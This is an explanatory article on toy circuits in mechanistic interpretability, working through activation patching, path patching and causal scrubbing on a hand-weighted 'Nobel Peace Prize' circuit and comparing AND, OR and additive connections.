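# Toy circuits for teaching and testing mechanistic interpretability, and how real circuits differ

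## Circuits, patching and why artificial examples are used

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled binary. Researchers look for circuits, which are small groups of parts that together produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right city. A toy circuit is one that a person specified, on paper or in the weights of a small network, so how it works is known in advance. Toy circuits are used to teach newcomers how the field's experiments work and to test whether a method for finding circuits can find one that is known to be there.

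### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

The computation begins with a lookup. An embedding matrix holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and the network fetches the vector for each token of the prompt. From there on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ as

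$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP adds. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers wrote. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it copies. A "previous token head", for example, always attends to the previous position, regardless of which token is there.

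An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at that position, passes it through a nonlinear function (often one that turns negative values into zero), multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds that vector to the stream. So a neuron can respond to a combination of facts once attention heads have brought them together at one position.

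After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix. This gives each vocabulary token a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum (leaving aside a normalisation step), with a separate contribution from every head and neuron. The smallest network that Elhage and colleagues consider has no layers and only embeds a token and unembeds it again. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance "Obama" after "Barack", because using tokens before the current one requires an attention head.

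The residual stream is also crowded, because one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is a landmark") than it has dimensions, so features share directions.

### What counts as a circuit

We can draw a transformer's computation as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons, with the embeddings at one end and the logits at the other. An edge runs from one node to a later node that receives its output. Because every layer adds to the same running sum, an edge can skip layers, for example from layer 2 to layer 9. A circuit is the subset of nodes and edges responsible for one behaviour.

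Researchers choose how finely to divide the network, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nodes can be whole heads or single neurons, and some studies use a separate node for each token position. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 32,000 edges. A circuit for one task may use a few dozen or a thousand of them.

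The best-known small example continues repeated text. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 confidently continues with "athan". Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, set out the minimal mechanism, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

- At the position of the first "athan", a previous token head adds a vector that amounts to "the token before this one was N".
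- At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position carrying that label, finds the first "athan", and raises the logit for "athan".

That makes two heads with an edge between them. Cut the edge and the induction head has no label to match.

### Activation patching

Reading a network's activations (the numbers its components output on a given prompt) shows what information is present at some point, but not whether the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it by overwriting some activations in one run with those saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

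1. Choose two prompts that differ in one key fact. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" change the landmark and keep everything else.
2. Choose which activations to patch, say the output of one MLP layer.
3. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
4. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. See how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved. They usually land somewhere between their values in the two unpatched runs.
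6. Repeat for every other MLP layer.

If a patch shifts the output towards "Paris", the patched layer was carrying information about the landmark. Deleting the layer's output would be much less informative, because it would also damage other information in the same activations, including that the text is English and that it states a fact about a location.

The second prompt determines which piece of information the experiment traces. Patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language of the text. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in ..." locates what determines which attribute of the building the model recalls. This method misses components that treat both prompts alike. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds what distinguishes Merkel from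 Biden, but not what determines that the answer should be a country.

The usual measure of a patch's effect is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Nanda explains the benefit in *Attribution Patching* with a task about people's names. Circuits that only recognise that a name should come next raise the logits of both candidates equally, so their effect cancels out. The effect of a component that raises the logits of all cities equally cancels out too. The difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

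### Noising, denoising, ablation and paths

The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version that does not. If the behaviour is answering "Rome", the Colosseum prompt is clean and the Louvre prompt is corrupted.

Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour, as in the six steps above. This tests whether the patched activations are necessary. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to see which ones bring back "Rome", which tests whether they are sufficient. Nanda considers sufficiency much stronger evidence, since a single activation that flips the whole answer very probably holds the key information. Heimersheim and Nanda give the two more equal weight. They warn that the two methods are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other, so a researcher who runs only one can miss parts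 of a circuit.

Ablation removes a component's information by replacing its activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over many prompts, and resampling, which is a form of noising, uses the value from some other prompt. Zero is not a special value for the network, so later layers may receive an input unlike anything from training, and the resulting damage is then weak evidence of what the component did. Averages are safer, but they can also be unrealistic. Rai and colleagues describe activations that all lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling avoids this problem because it inserts a value that the network produced on some prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because more interpretability projects have used it.

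All of these replace a component's output for every later component at once. Path patching instead changes only what one chosen component receives from another, and leaves the sender's other effects unchanged. Suppose head A influences the output and head B reads from A. A may act through B, or it may write to the output directly while B only boosts or dampens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching whole components does not distinguish these two cases, but path patching does, because A connects directly to the output only in the second.

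Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the idea exact with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to a running sum. Written out in full, the output is

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1(x + f_0(x))$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Give every appearance its own label:

$$x_1 + f_0(x_2) + f_1(x_3 + f_0(x_4))$$

A researcher can then feed the corrupted input into $x_4$ alone and the clean input everywhere else. This affects only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. If the output does not change, then on those prompts $f_1$ does not use what $f_0$ computed, though it might on others.

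### Nobody has the answer key

Such a search produces a list of nodes and edges. For a model trained on ordinary text, nobody can say whether the list is right, because training adjusts the weights to improve predictions and leaves no description of the algorithm behind. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a procedure for checking circuits must itself be tested to show that it accepts true circuits and rejects false ones. This requires models whose true circuits are known, which rules out the models people care about. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists the lack of accepted evaluation metrics among the field's main problems.

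One substitute is to use circuits that researchers worked out by hand as the answer key. Conmy and colleagues did this to test their automated method, but conceded that the hand-derived circuits probably include some edges that don't belong and miss some that do. So when the method disagrees with a hand-derived circuit, the method may be right.

Another substitute for an answer key is a faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour on a task when everything outside the circuit is given replacement values. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size, meaning the one that more reliably reproduces the task behaviour on unseen prompts. In most tasks, they judged this by how often the circuit's answers matched the full model's. They compared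 circuits found by four automated methods on four language-model tasks. Depending on the method, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Faithfulness disagrees with a simple count of correct answers too often to replace an answer key, although that count also depends on replacing everything outside the circuit and so doesn't show the mechanism directly either.

This is why networks whose mechanism is already known are appealing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports no consensus on which network should be the field's standard subject of study, as the fruit fly is in biology, and researchers have built very different kinds of artificial examples.

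### Five kinds of artificial example

A circuit imagined on paper has no weights. Its inventor specifies what each part does, such as which word a head copies or which combination of words a neuron responds to, and stipulates that nothing else matters. The reader then works out by logic what every patch must do. Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" is of this kind. Such a circuit is ideal for a first lesson because its mechanism is completely known and a student can check each answer without a computer. It can't be used to test software because there is no model to run.

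Setting the weights by hand gives a network that runs. As of 2026, Papailiopoulos maintains a public leaderboard of the smallest transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The smallest hand-set network listed has 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one has 62. A hand-set network proves that the architecture can represent addition, including lining up digits and carrying, but not that training would find the same solution. According to the leaderboard, the gap exists because hand-set weights "don't need to be discoverable" by training. Hand-set networks are appealing for teaching because the designer can state the purpose of every weight, though this quickly becomes laborious as tasks grow.

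*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that translates a human-written program into transformer weights, so that each step of the program corresponds to known components. Lindner and colleagues recommend the compiled transformers both as a teaching aid and as ground truth for testing interpretability methods. Gupta and colleagues object to the second use because most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero and none of its features are in superposition. A method could therefore do well on compiled transformers and fail on an ordinary network.

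Their own alternative, InterpBench, is a collection of networks trained to contain a prescribed circuit. The training rewards chosen components for carrying out chosen steps and penalises all other components for influencing the answer. Researchers then know which component performs which step, but training determines how the weights inside each component do it, much as in a natural network. This makes InterpBench suitable for testing circuit-finding methods, which have to identify components and connections, but less suitable for beginners, because nobody can read the mechanism off the weights.

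The last kind is a small network trained on a simple task. Strictly speaking, it contains no toy circuit, because researchers specify only the task and not the mechanism. They use it to test whether they can completely understand even a tiny network. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, is a set of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's researchers spent the most time on recurrent networks (an older design that reads its input one item at a time) trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They could explain a 10-parameter network well enough to derive its error rate, about 1 in 13,000, from the weights. They more or less understand one with 32 parameters.

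The researchers could not fully explain how a 432-parameter network performs its task. They found some neurons that track running maximums, and by extending that idea they built a network by hand that performs the task with 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But even with a good algorithm for the task, they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade version.

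## Building and patching the Nobel Peace Prize circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda's imagined circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" has two components:

- Head L0H0 (layer 0, head 0) is a previous token head. It copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
- Neuron L1N42 (layer 1, neuron 42) reads the mix of the two embeddings at that position and raises the logit for "Prize".

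Nothing else in the network matters, though Heimersheim and Nanda note that real circuits are typically much messier. They gave no weights, so the ones below are added for illustration and make every result easy to check by hand.

### Giving the circuit weights

Let the residual stream hold four numbers at each position:

- $n$ is 1 if the current token is "Nobel", otherwise 0.
- $e$ is 1 if the current token is "Peace", otherwise 0.
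- $p$ is 1 if L0H0 has copied "Nobel" from the previous position, otherwise 0.
- $z$ is the score for "Prize".

The embedding sets $n$ and $e$. L0H0 puts all its attention on the previous position, reads $n$ there, and adds it to $p$ at the current position. L1N42 then adds its output to $z$. The unembedding takes $z$ as the logit for "Prize" and gives every other token a logit of 0. Altogether,

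$$\text{logit(Prize)} = 10 \cdot \text{ReLU}(p + e - 1)$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. At the position of "Peace", the stream fills up like this:

| Stage | $n$ | $e$ | $p$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After L0H0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After L1N42 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The −1 makes the neuron an AND gate. The sum is 1 when both words are present, 0 when only one is, and −1 when neither is, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the same formula, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), as the simplest way for a model to recognise an athlete from two name tokens. Without the ReLU, each word would add 10 to the logit whether or not the other was present.

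If the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, a logit of 10 gives "Prize" a probability of about 96%, and a logit of 0 gives it 0.1%. Because every other logit is 0, the logit for "Prize" equals the logit difference between "Prize" and any wrong answer.

Elhage and colleagues explain how a previous token head like L0H0 can find the position before its own. In the models they studied, each position has its own embedding, which affects the head's queries and keys. If these embeddings follow sine waves, moving one position rotates the vector, and the head's query and key matrices can build in that rotation. At the first position, L0H0 has no earlier token to attend to, so it attends to "Nobel" itself and sets $p$ to 1 there. This is harmless because $e$ is 0 at that position.

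### Why the copied word needs its own directions

Suppose L0H0 added the previous word's embedding to the stream unchanged, so that a copied "Nobel" went into $n$ instead of $p$. At the second position of "Nobel Peace", the embedding would set $e$ to 1 and the head would set $n$ to 1. At the same position in "Peace Nobel", the embedding would set $n$ to 1 and the head would set $e$ to 1. The sums are identical, and later layers receive only the sum, so the network would also complete "Peace Nobel" with "Prize".

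The neuron would also respond to repeated words. "Nobel Nobel" would give $n = 2$ and $e = 0$, so a neuron computing $\text{ReLU}(n + e - 1)$ would respond to it exactly as it does to "Nobel Peace". Changing the weights can't fix this. The point for "Nobel Peace", $(1, 1)$, is halfway between "Nobel Nobel" at $(2, 0)$ and "Peace Peace" at $(0, 2)$, so any weighted sum of $n$ and $e$ at that point is the average of its values at the other two. A single neuron that responds to "Nobel Peace" must therefore respond at least as strongly to "Nobel Nobel" or "Peace Peace".

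The head avoids all this by writing into a separate subspace, a set of directions in the stream that the current word's embedding does not use. Here that subspace holds a single number, $p$. For "Peace Nobel", $p$ and $e$ are both 0 at the second position, so the neuron does not activate.

Trained networks have room to do the same. Elhage and colleagues note that each head works with a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and that heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap. They believe some of the stream's subspaces are often reserved for tokens other than the current one. Google DeepMind's team found something like this in the language model Pythia 2.8B. When it processes an athlete's name, its first two layers roughly add the embeddings of the name's tokens, each in a different subspace, so "Duncan" remains distinguishable as a first name or a surname.

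### Patching against two random words

The clean prompt is "Nobel Peace" and the corrupted prompt is "X Y", where X and Y are random words other than "Nobel" and "Peace". The logit is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

To noise the head, we run the network on "X Y" and save L0H0's output at the second position, which is $p = 0$. We then run "Nobel Peace" with that value in place of the head's own output. The second word still sets $e$ to 1, so the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$ and the logit falls from 10 to 0. To denoise the head, we save $p = 1$ from the clean run and insert it into the run on "X Y". Since $e$ is 0 in that run, the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(1 + 0 - 1) = 0$ and the logit stays at 0.

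The other patches follow in the same way:

| Patched component | Noising: logit in the "Nobel Peace" run | Denoising: logit in the "X Y" run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| First word's embedding | 0 | 0 |
| Second word's embedding | 0 | 0 |
| Head L0H0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron L1N42 | 0 | 10 |
| Any other component | 10 | 0 |

Noising finds every part of the circuit, while denoising finds only the neuron. A researcher who ran only the denoising experiments might conclude that one neuron stores the whole phrase and miss the head that brings "Nobel" across. Restoring either "Nobel" or "Peace" alone does nothing because the other word is still missing. Restoring the neuron works because its saved output comes from a run in which both words were present. A component saved from a clean run has already received clean inputs from everything before it, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider crucial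 to understanding denoising.

The last row of the table is a useful control. In a real network, we can't assume that the other components don't matter, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated states as well as the suspected ones. If those patches also move the logit, the effect may come from general damage.

The circuit also shows how the choice of replacement value can change a result. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset begin with "Nobel" and half end with "Peace", independently of each other. Mean ablation of the head replaces $p$ with its average, 0.5, and the logit on "Nobel Peace" becomes 5, which the intact circuit never produces on any prompt. If we replace both $p$ and $e$ with their averages, the logit is always 0. If we resample them from two separately drawn prompts, both are 1 a quarter of the time, and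 the logit is then 10. Zero ablation gives the same results as noising with "X Y", but only because these weights use 0 for "absent". Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that in real models the choice between zeros, averages and resampled values may change which circuit a researcher recovers for the same task.

### Changing one word at a time

The prompt "X Y" replaces both words, so we can't tell from its results which component depends on which word. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two narrower corrupted prompts, "X Peace" and "Nobel Y", which each replace only one word. The logit is 0 on both prompts because the neuron activates only when both original words are present.

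| Patched component | "X Peace": noising | "X Peace": denoising | "Nobel Y": noising | "Nobel Y": denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| First word's embedding | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second word's embedding | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Head L0H0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Neuron L1N42 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With "X Peace", patching the first word's embedding, the head or the neuron affects the output, because these lie on the route "Nobel" takes. Patching the second word's embedding has no effect, because it is the same in both prompts. With "Nobel Y", patching the second word's embedding or the neuron affects the output, but patching the head does not, because it copies "Nobel" in both runs. Together, these results show that the head carries information about the first word only and that the two routes meet at the neuron.

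Noising and denoising now find the same components. When one word is already correct, the AND gate needs just one more input, so restoring any one component along that input's route is enough. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising is typically not sensitive enough and noising is typically too sensitive, and a narrow set of prompts reduces both problems. They recommend narrow changes for exploration, when the aim is to learn what each component tracks.

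To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend the opposite. The researcher noises everything outside the proposed circuit and checks that the behaviour survives, using corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit should depend on. Suppose a researcher explored only with "X Peace" and proposed a circuit consisting of the first word, the head and the neuron. If the researcher also tests the circuit with "X Peace", noising replaces the second word's embedding with an identical one, so the logit stays at 10 and the incomplete circuit passes. The circuit fails with "X Y" because the neuron no longer receives "Peace".

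### Choosing the corrupted prompt

In a sentence with more going on, there are more ways to change one thing. Heimersheim and Nanda go through several for "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary":

- Ending with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" makes "John" the answer. The answer also moves from second to first place in the opening phrase, so patching traces both which name it is and where it stood.
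- Starting with "Mary and John" and having Mary give the milk also makes "John" the answer, but keeps it in second place. Patching then traces the name but not its position.
- Having Alice give the milk means that neither opening name appears again. Patching then finds components that depend on a name being repeated at all.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions using two kinds of corrupted prompt. One changes the correct option's label symbol and the other changes its content, which separates choosing an answer from attaching the right label to it.

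The prompts should also line up position by position. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the format and length of each prompt fixed. If the corrupted prompt for the Nobel circuit had an extra word in front, its second position would hold a different part of the phrase, and patching by position would insert an unrelated value.

Results can also vary with the random words chosen for the corrupted prompt. In the toy circuit, all other words have the same embedding, so one corrupted prompt is enough. Real words each have their own associations, so averaging over many of them reduces the effect of an unlucky choice. Researchers comparing circuit-finding methods need to use the same replacements, so MIB, a benchmark described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), fixes a corrupted prompt for every input in advance.

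### Patching single connections

Noising the embedding of the second word, "Peace", breaks the circuit, but this doesn't show where the network uses that word. The head might depend on it to copy at the right time, the neuron might depend on it to recognise the phrase, or both. Path patching can distinguish these possibilities.

Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two words, $h$ for the head and $f$ for the neuron. The final vector at the second position is a sum, as in the two-layer network of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and we can number each appearance of a word separately:

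$$x_2^{(1)} + h(x_1^{(2)}, x_2^{(3)}) + f\big(x_2^{(4)} + h(x_1^{(5)}, x_2^{(6)})\big)$$

Each of the six copies stands for one path from a word to the output. Copy 4 is the second word going straight into the neuron, and copy 5 is the first word reaching the neuron through the head. Corrupting either takes the logit to 0. Copy 6 is the second word's influence on the head whose output the neuron reads. Corrupting it alone leaves the logit at 10 because the head attends by position, regardless of the current word. Copies 1, 2 and 3 don't matter either, since the unembedding reads only $z$. So the network needs "Peace" only as an input to the neuron.

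Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turn such a result into a score. They corrupt every path that a hypothesis treats as unimportant and measure the average change in the output. They then divide this by the change from corrupting the whole input and subtract the ratio from 1. A hypothesis that keeps copies 4 and 5 scores 100%, since the output doesn't change. One that keeps only copy 5 scores 0%, because the AND gate needs both paths and the logit still falls by the full 10.

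The first published procedure for path patching, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), takes a sending component and a receiving one. With L0H0 as the sender and L1N42 as the receiver, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on "Nobel Peace" and on "X Y", and save the activations of the attention heads.
2. Run "Nobel Peace" again with L0H0 set to its value from "X Y" and every other attention head held at its clean value. Save what L1N42 now computes, which is 0.
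3. Run "Nobel Peace" a last time, with L1N42 set to that saved 0 and no other change.

In the last run, the logit falls from 10 to 0 even though L0H0 is clean, so L0H0's entire effect on the answer passes through the neuron.

Whether an effect counts as "direct" depends on which components researchers hold fixed. This procedure holds attention heads fixed in the second step but recomputes MLP layers. If researchers used it to measure L0H0's direct effect on the logits, with the final residual stream as the receiver, patching the head would change the recomputed neuron. The logit would fall to 0, and the head would seem to act on "Prize" directly. Holding the neuron fixed as well correctly shows that the head has no direct effect in this circuit.

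### Cross-sections and necessary parts

Heimersheim and Nanda also patch individual connections between components, and find that noising and denoising require different numbers of them. Denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to L0H0 and from "Peace" to L1N42, is enough to restore the answer on "X Y". Readers established in the forum comments on their guide that the two patches must happen in the same run, since either alone leaves the neuron with only one of its inputs.

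To preserve the answer on "Nobel Peace" while noising everything else, the researcher must leave three connections clean: from "Nobel" to L0H0, from L0H0 to L1N42, and from "Peace" to L1N42. (The neuron's connection to the logits must also stay clean, but it is not included in the count.) The connection from the head to the neuron is the one that the denoising experiment doesn't require. There, the researcher doesn't need to patch it, because once L0H0 receives "Nobel" it computes the right output, which the network passes on to the neuron. In the noising experiment, corrupting this connection gives the neuron $p = 0$ even if the head's output is correct.

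This is why denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit. One commenter on the forum version defines a cross-section as a set of nodes whose removal splits the graph in two. Everything that distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one must cross such a set on its way to the output, so restoring the whole set restores the answer. The Nobel circuit has three minimal ones:

- the two embeddings
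- the head and the second word's embedding
- the neuron

Only the neuron forms a cross-section by itself, so it was the only component that worked when we denoised one at a time against "X Y". Restoring the first word and the head together has no effect, because both are on the path from "Nobel", and the input from "Peace" is still missing.

A cross-section can also be too large to be informative. If we restore the entire residual stream at every position after any layer, the rest of the network receives the same inputs as in the clean run and must give the clean answer. This happens in any transformer on any task. Denoising is therefore more informative when the patched set is smaller, but even a small successful set may leave out all the earlier parts of the circuit.

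Noising tests each part separately, and it finds the head and both embeddings because the AND gate fails if any input is missing. If the neuron were an OR gate that accepted either word, noising one word would not change the logit. Noising also doesn't show the order of the parts. Noising any of the four necessary parts with activations from "X Y" lowers the logit from 10 to 0, so the narrower prompts or path patching are needed to show that the head comes between the first word and the neuron.

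### Causal scrubbing

Path patching shows which connections the answer depends on, but not what information they carry. The head might pass on whether the previous word was "Nobel", or something broader, such as whether it was a surname. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests such claims by replacing an activation with one from any other prompt that should be equivalent if the claim is true. Heimersheim and Nanda sketch a version for their circuit that uses a "Nobel Y" prompt for the path through the head and an "X Peace" prompt for the path from "Peace" to the neuron.

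The researcher first states a hypothesis in which every important component has a meaning. Here, L0H0 represents whether the first word is "Nobel", the second word's embedding represents whether that word is "Peace", and L1N42 represents whether both are true. The procedure then works backwards from the output. For the reference prompt "Nobel Peace", it might go like this:

1. The neuron should represent that both words are present, so choose a prompt that agrees with the reference prompt on this. Among two-word prompts, only "Nobel Peace" does. Take everything else that reaches the logits from a random prompt, such as "green table".
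2. For the neuron's input from the head, choose any prompt beginning with "Nobel", such as "Nobel laureate". For its input from the second word, choose any prompt ending with "Peace", such as "world Peace". Take its remaining inputs from another random prompt.
3. For the head's own input, choose again among prompts beginning with "Nobel", perhaps "Nobel medal". The second word should not affect the head, so take that from a random prompt too.
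4. Compute forwards from these inputs. The head gives $p = 1$, the second word gives $e = 1$, and the logit is 10.

The neuron produced the right answer from "Nobel medal" and "world Peace", neither of which is completed by "Prize". The researcher repeats this for many reference prompts and compares the network's average performance with and without the replacements. When the reference prompt is "Nobel laureate", the first step can replace it with "world Peace", because the neuron should not fire on either. The later steps then have to match "world Peace", and the logit is correctly 0.

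A wrong hypothesis allows replacements that break the circuit. If the hypothesis leaves out the second word, the neuron receives $e$ from a random prompt and the logit is usually 0. If it describes the head as detecting surnames, the procedure may choose "Einstein laureate" for the head's input, and $p$ becomes 0. This second error can be detected only if the dataset contains another surname. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. The method also cannot run a test if the dataset has no suitable prompts for it.

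The researcher must also decide how many random prompts to use for the parts that shouldn't matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same random prompt for all unimportant paths by default. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* draws a new random prompt for each component and uses it for all of that component's unimportant inputs. Drawing more prompts separately makes the test stricter, because it also breaks any relationship between the unimportant inputs. Both choices give the same result for the Nobel circuit, because its unimportant paths don't affect the logit.

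The toy circuit passes perfectly because its hypothesis fully describes how it works. Redwood Research also tried the method on a small transformer trained to check whether parentheses balance. They scored hypotheses on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with the labels shuffled. A hypothesis about which three heads inform the output, and what two of them read, scored 88%. Adding a claim about what the third head reads lowered the score to 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, often stacked several layers deep, so small errors in the description have more chances to affect the output.

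## Telling AND, OR and additive connections apart

Noising found every part of the Nobel circuit, and denoising found only the neuron, because the neuron needs both words. If either word were enough, the two methods would swap results. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a hypothetical three-component circuit inside a much larger network. Component C reads from A and B, and only C connects to the output.

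If C computes A AND B, it behaves like the Nobel neuron, so noising finds all three components and denoising finds only C.

Now suppose C computes A OR B. Denoising any one of the components restores the output. Noising A alone does nothing because B is still clean, and the reverse holds for B, so only noising C breaks the behaviour. (The published guide has "denoising" in two places in this example where it should have "noising".)

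| Circuit | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C |
| C = A OR B | C | A, B and C |

Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one cause at a time detects neither. Mueller proposes testing in both directions, by switching a component off where it is active and on where it is not, and keeping it if either change affects the behaviour.

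Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Backup heads are a different case, because they take over only when another head fails. When several components push a network towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, and each has a measurable effect of its own.

### How AND shades into addition

The Nobel neuron is an AND gate only because of its bias of −1. Call the bias $b$, so that

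$$\text{logit(Prize)} = 10 \cdot \text{ReLU}(p + e + b)$$

and raise it:

| Bias $b$ | Neither word | One word | Both words | One word's share of the full logit | Loss from noising one input | Gain from denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 33% | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

With a bias of 0, each word adds 10 whether or not the other is present, so the connection is additive. With a bias of −0.5, one word alone adds something, but both together add more than twice as much, which falls between addition and AND.

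Noising one input costs 10 in every row, so a researcher who only noises can't distinguish these three neurons. The denoising column is what separates them. If $f(p, e)$ is the logit, the loss from noising the first input minus the gain from denoising it is

$$[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$$

This comes to 10, 5 and 0 for the three rows. A positive value means the inputs need each other, zero means they add, and a negative value means each can stand in for the other.

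No choice of $b$ makes the value negative, because ReLU has a lower bound but no upper bound. An OR gate needs an upper bound so that the second input adds nothing once the first is present. One way to build it is to give "Prize" a constant boost of 10 and use a neuron that cancels the boost when both words are missing: $10 - 10 \cdot \text{ReLU}(1 - p - e)$. Either word alone then gives a logit of 10, both together also give 10, and the formula above gives −10.

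### A two-head model of all three gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the three kinds of connection into a transformer small enough to work through by hand. It has one layer, two attention heads and a residual stream holding a single number. The input is zero, so each head outputs only its own constant. A function $m$ then acts on the sum $x$ of the two outputs. Corrupting a head's edge means replacing that head's output with 0.

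| Gate | Head outputs | $m(x)$ | Both heads | Only $A_1$ | Only $A_2$ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 and 1 | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 and 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adder | 1 and 1.5 | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

With noising, all three automated circuit-finding methods tested found both heads of the AND gate and both heads of the adder, but none found both heads of the OR gate.

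ACDC, the automated method of Conmy and colleagues, is a greedy search. It removes one edge at a time and restores it only if the output changes noticeably. On the OR gate, removing head $A_1$ lowers $x$ from 2 to 1 and the output stays at 1, so ACDC discards $A_1$ permanently. Removing $A_2$ then lowers $x$ from 1 to 0 and the output falls to 0, so ACDC keeps $A_2$. If it had started with $A_2$, it would have kept $A_1$ instead.

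EdgePruning also finds one head. It gives every edge an adjustable mask and trains the masks to reproduce the model's output with as few edges as possible. A second OR edge adds nothing to the output and increases the edge count, so training drops it. The masks' starting values determine which edge remains.

Edge attribution patching finds neither head. The pattern reverses with denoising. All three methods then find both heads of the OR gate and the adder, but ACDC and EdgePruning find one head of the AND gate, and edge attribution patching finds neither.

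### What a gradient at one point can show

Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every edge, which is slow when there are tens of thousands of edges. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). It multiplies the change that a patch would make to an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

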